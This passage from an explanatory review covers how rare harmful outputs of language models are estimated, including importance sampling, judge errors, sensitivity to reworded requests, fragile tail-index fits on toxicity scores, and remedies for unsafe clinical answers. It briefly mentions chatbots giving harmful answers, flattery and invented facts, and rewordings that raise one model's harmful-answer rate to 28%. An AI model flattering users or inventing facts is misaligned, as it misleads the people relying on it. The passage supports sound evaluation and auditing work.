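In the researchers' tests, importance sampling matched ordinary sampling with 10 to 20 times fewer answers. It works well only if the altered model resembles the original. If the altered model almost never produces one kind of harmful answer that the original sometimes gives, the estimate will usually be too low. Angell and colleagues reduced this risk by mixing the two models' probabilities, or by switching to the original model after the first few tokens.

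The judge can cause larger errors. If it wrongly flags 1 in 1,000 harmless answers, a true rate of 1 in 10,000 will look like about 1 in 900. The method also needs access to the model's weights, which outside auditors of commercial chatbots seldom have. The tests covered harmful requests, flattery and invented facts, but not missing warnings.

In *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models*, Dorman, Gillman and colleagues (2026) generate rare outputs without altering the model's internal activity. Their program cuts off a text at some point, has the model write a new ending, and favours changes that lead towards the rare behaviour. So far, they have used it only to find stories that are hard to read or have extreme probabilities, on a tiny model that writes children's stories.

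An accurate estimate for one wording of a question can be far off for another. Angell and colleagues had another model reword the requests in 25 ways without trying to trick the chatbot. For one request, Llama-3.1-8B's estimated probability of a harmful answer was about 1 in 8 million with the original wording and 28% with the worst rewording. An audit should test several wordings of each question.

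They also used their estimates to predict the worst case among new questions. If a share $F(\tau)$ of test questions has a risk of at most $\tau$, the chance that at least one of $n$ new questions exceeds $\tau$ is $1 - F(\tau)^n$. When 1% of questions exceed $\tau$, the chance that at least one of 100 new questions does is 63%. The predictions were accurate, but the researchers split the rewordings at random, so versions of the same request could appear in both the test set and the "new" set. Questions from real users might be harder to predict.

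### Why the shape of a tail is hard to measure

Some researchers try to predict failures worse than any they have seen. They fit a curve to the worst scores and estimate its tail index, $\xi$, which describes how quickly scores become rarer as they get more extreme. A value above 0 means a heavy tail, in which extreme scores remain fairly common, and a value below 0 means the scores have an upper limit.

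*Large and Moderate Deviations for Conservative Tail-Index Estimation* (2026) points out that small errors in this estimate can matter a lot. If the chance of exceeding a value falls with the square of that value, a result ten times as bad is 100 times rarer, compared with 1,000 times rarer if it falls with the cube.

*Tail-Shape Estimation in LLM Evaluation Is Fragile* (Zhou, 2026) reports three misleading results from measuring the toxicity of four open models' outputs. In one, a pilot with 2,000 prompts, adding noise to a model's inputs seemed to raise its tail index from 0.69 to 0.97. With 30,000 prompts, the difference shrank from 0.28 to 0.009. The pilot had used only the worst 5% of outputs, or 100 scores, and the fit had passed a standard test.

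The second came from the toxicity scores, which can't exceed 1. Many of the worst outputs scored just below that limit, which distorted the curve and made the tails look heavy. After Zhou converted the scores to a scale without a limit, the tail indices were close to or below 0. In the third case, two models appeared to differ when the analysis started at the 97th percentile, but not at any of the four other starting points. Reporting only the result at the 97th percentile would have produced a false discovery.

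Zhou calculates that detecting a difference of 0.10 between two models' tail indices takes at least 31,400 prompts per model, and a difference of 0.20 takes 7,860. The study covered one set of prompts and never found a real difference, so it doesn't show that the tail index is always useless. But other researchers have had similar trouble. *Articulation Upper Bounds for Language Models* (2026) abandoned an attempt to estimate the highest possible score on several benchmarks because the fitted limit always equalled the highest score in the sample.

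Importance sampling avoids this criticism because it estimates the probability of a defined failure without assuming a shape for the tail. For most audits, the average of the worst 10% of scores is a safer summary than a tail index. Zhou recommends reporting that average alongside the mean.

### Choosing a remedy

The right remedy depends on which step loses the content. An audit that blames the compressor gives no reason to retrain the model.

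| Remedy | Failure it addresses | Main cost or limit |
|---|---|---|
| Quotas in training data | A filter discards rare warnings | Experts must define the protected classes |
| Harm-weighted loss | Training gives a dose no more weight than filler | Labels for critical tokens; little extra computing |
| Probability floor in sampling | Truncation forbids an unlikely caveat | More bad tokens at high temperatures |
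| Copying protected items | A compressor deletes "not" or a dose | Longer prompts |
| Fact-by-fact checks | An answer omits a required fact | Extra model calls; many omissions still get through |
| Rule check against a drug database | Known dangerous doses and combinations | Misses anything the database lacks |
| Expert review | Confident errors that programs miss | Staff time |

Abdullah, Cambria and Živković (2026), in *Neurosymbolic Alignment for Physiologically-Safe Clinical Language Models*, compared checking a model's answers with retraining the model. They tested versions of a 7-billion-parameter model on 500 invented clinical scenarios. In one version, a rule engine checked each answer and, if it found a problem, made the model try again, up to three times. Another version also gave the model feedback on what was wrong. For the retrained version, a scoring program based on a large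 medical database ranked the model's own answers, and the model learned to prefer the safer ones.

| Version | Passed the rule engine | Passed the scoring program |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 54.6% | 58.4% |
| Rule check with retries | 82.4% | 76.1% |
| Rule check with explanations | 83.7% | 79.4% |
| Retraining | 86.4% | 90.8% |

Each measure favours one version, because the rule engine also did the checking and the scoring program also guided the retraining. Doctors who didn't know which version had written an answer found physiologically impossible statements in 9.8% of answers from the plain rule-check version and 5.1% from the retrained one. They reviewed only 100 answers from each, so the difference could be due to chance.

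Retraining took 42.6 GPU-hours, about four times as much as a single round of the same kind of training. It adds no computation per answer, but 9.2% of the retrained model's answers still failed the scoring program. Abdullah and colleagues therefore suggest also checking answers that look doubtful when the model is in use. Such a check would be easier to keep current, because when a new drug interaction is discovered, a rule engine needs only a new entry, while their retraining has to be repeated in full.
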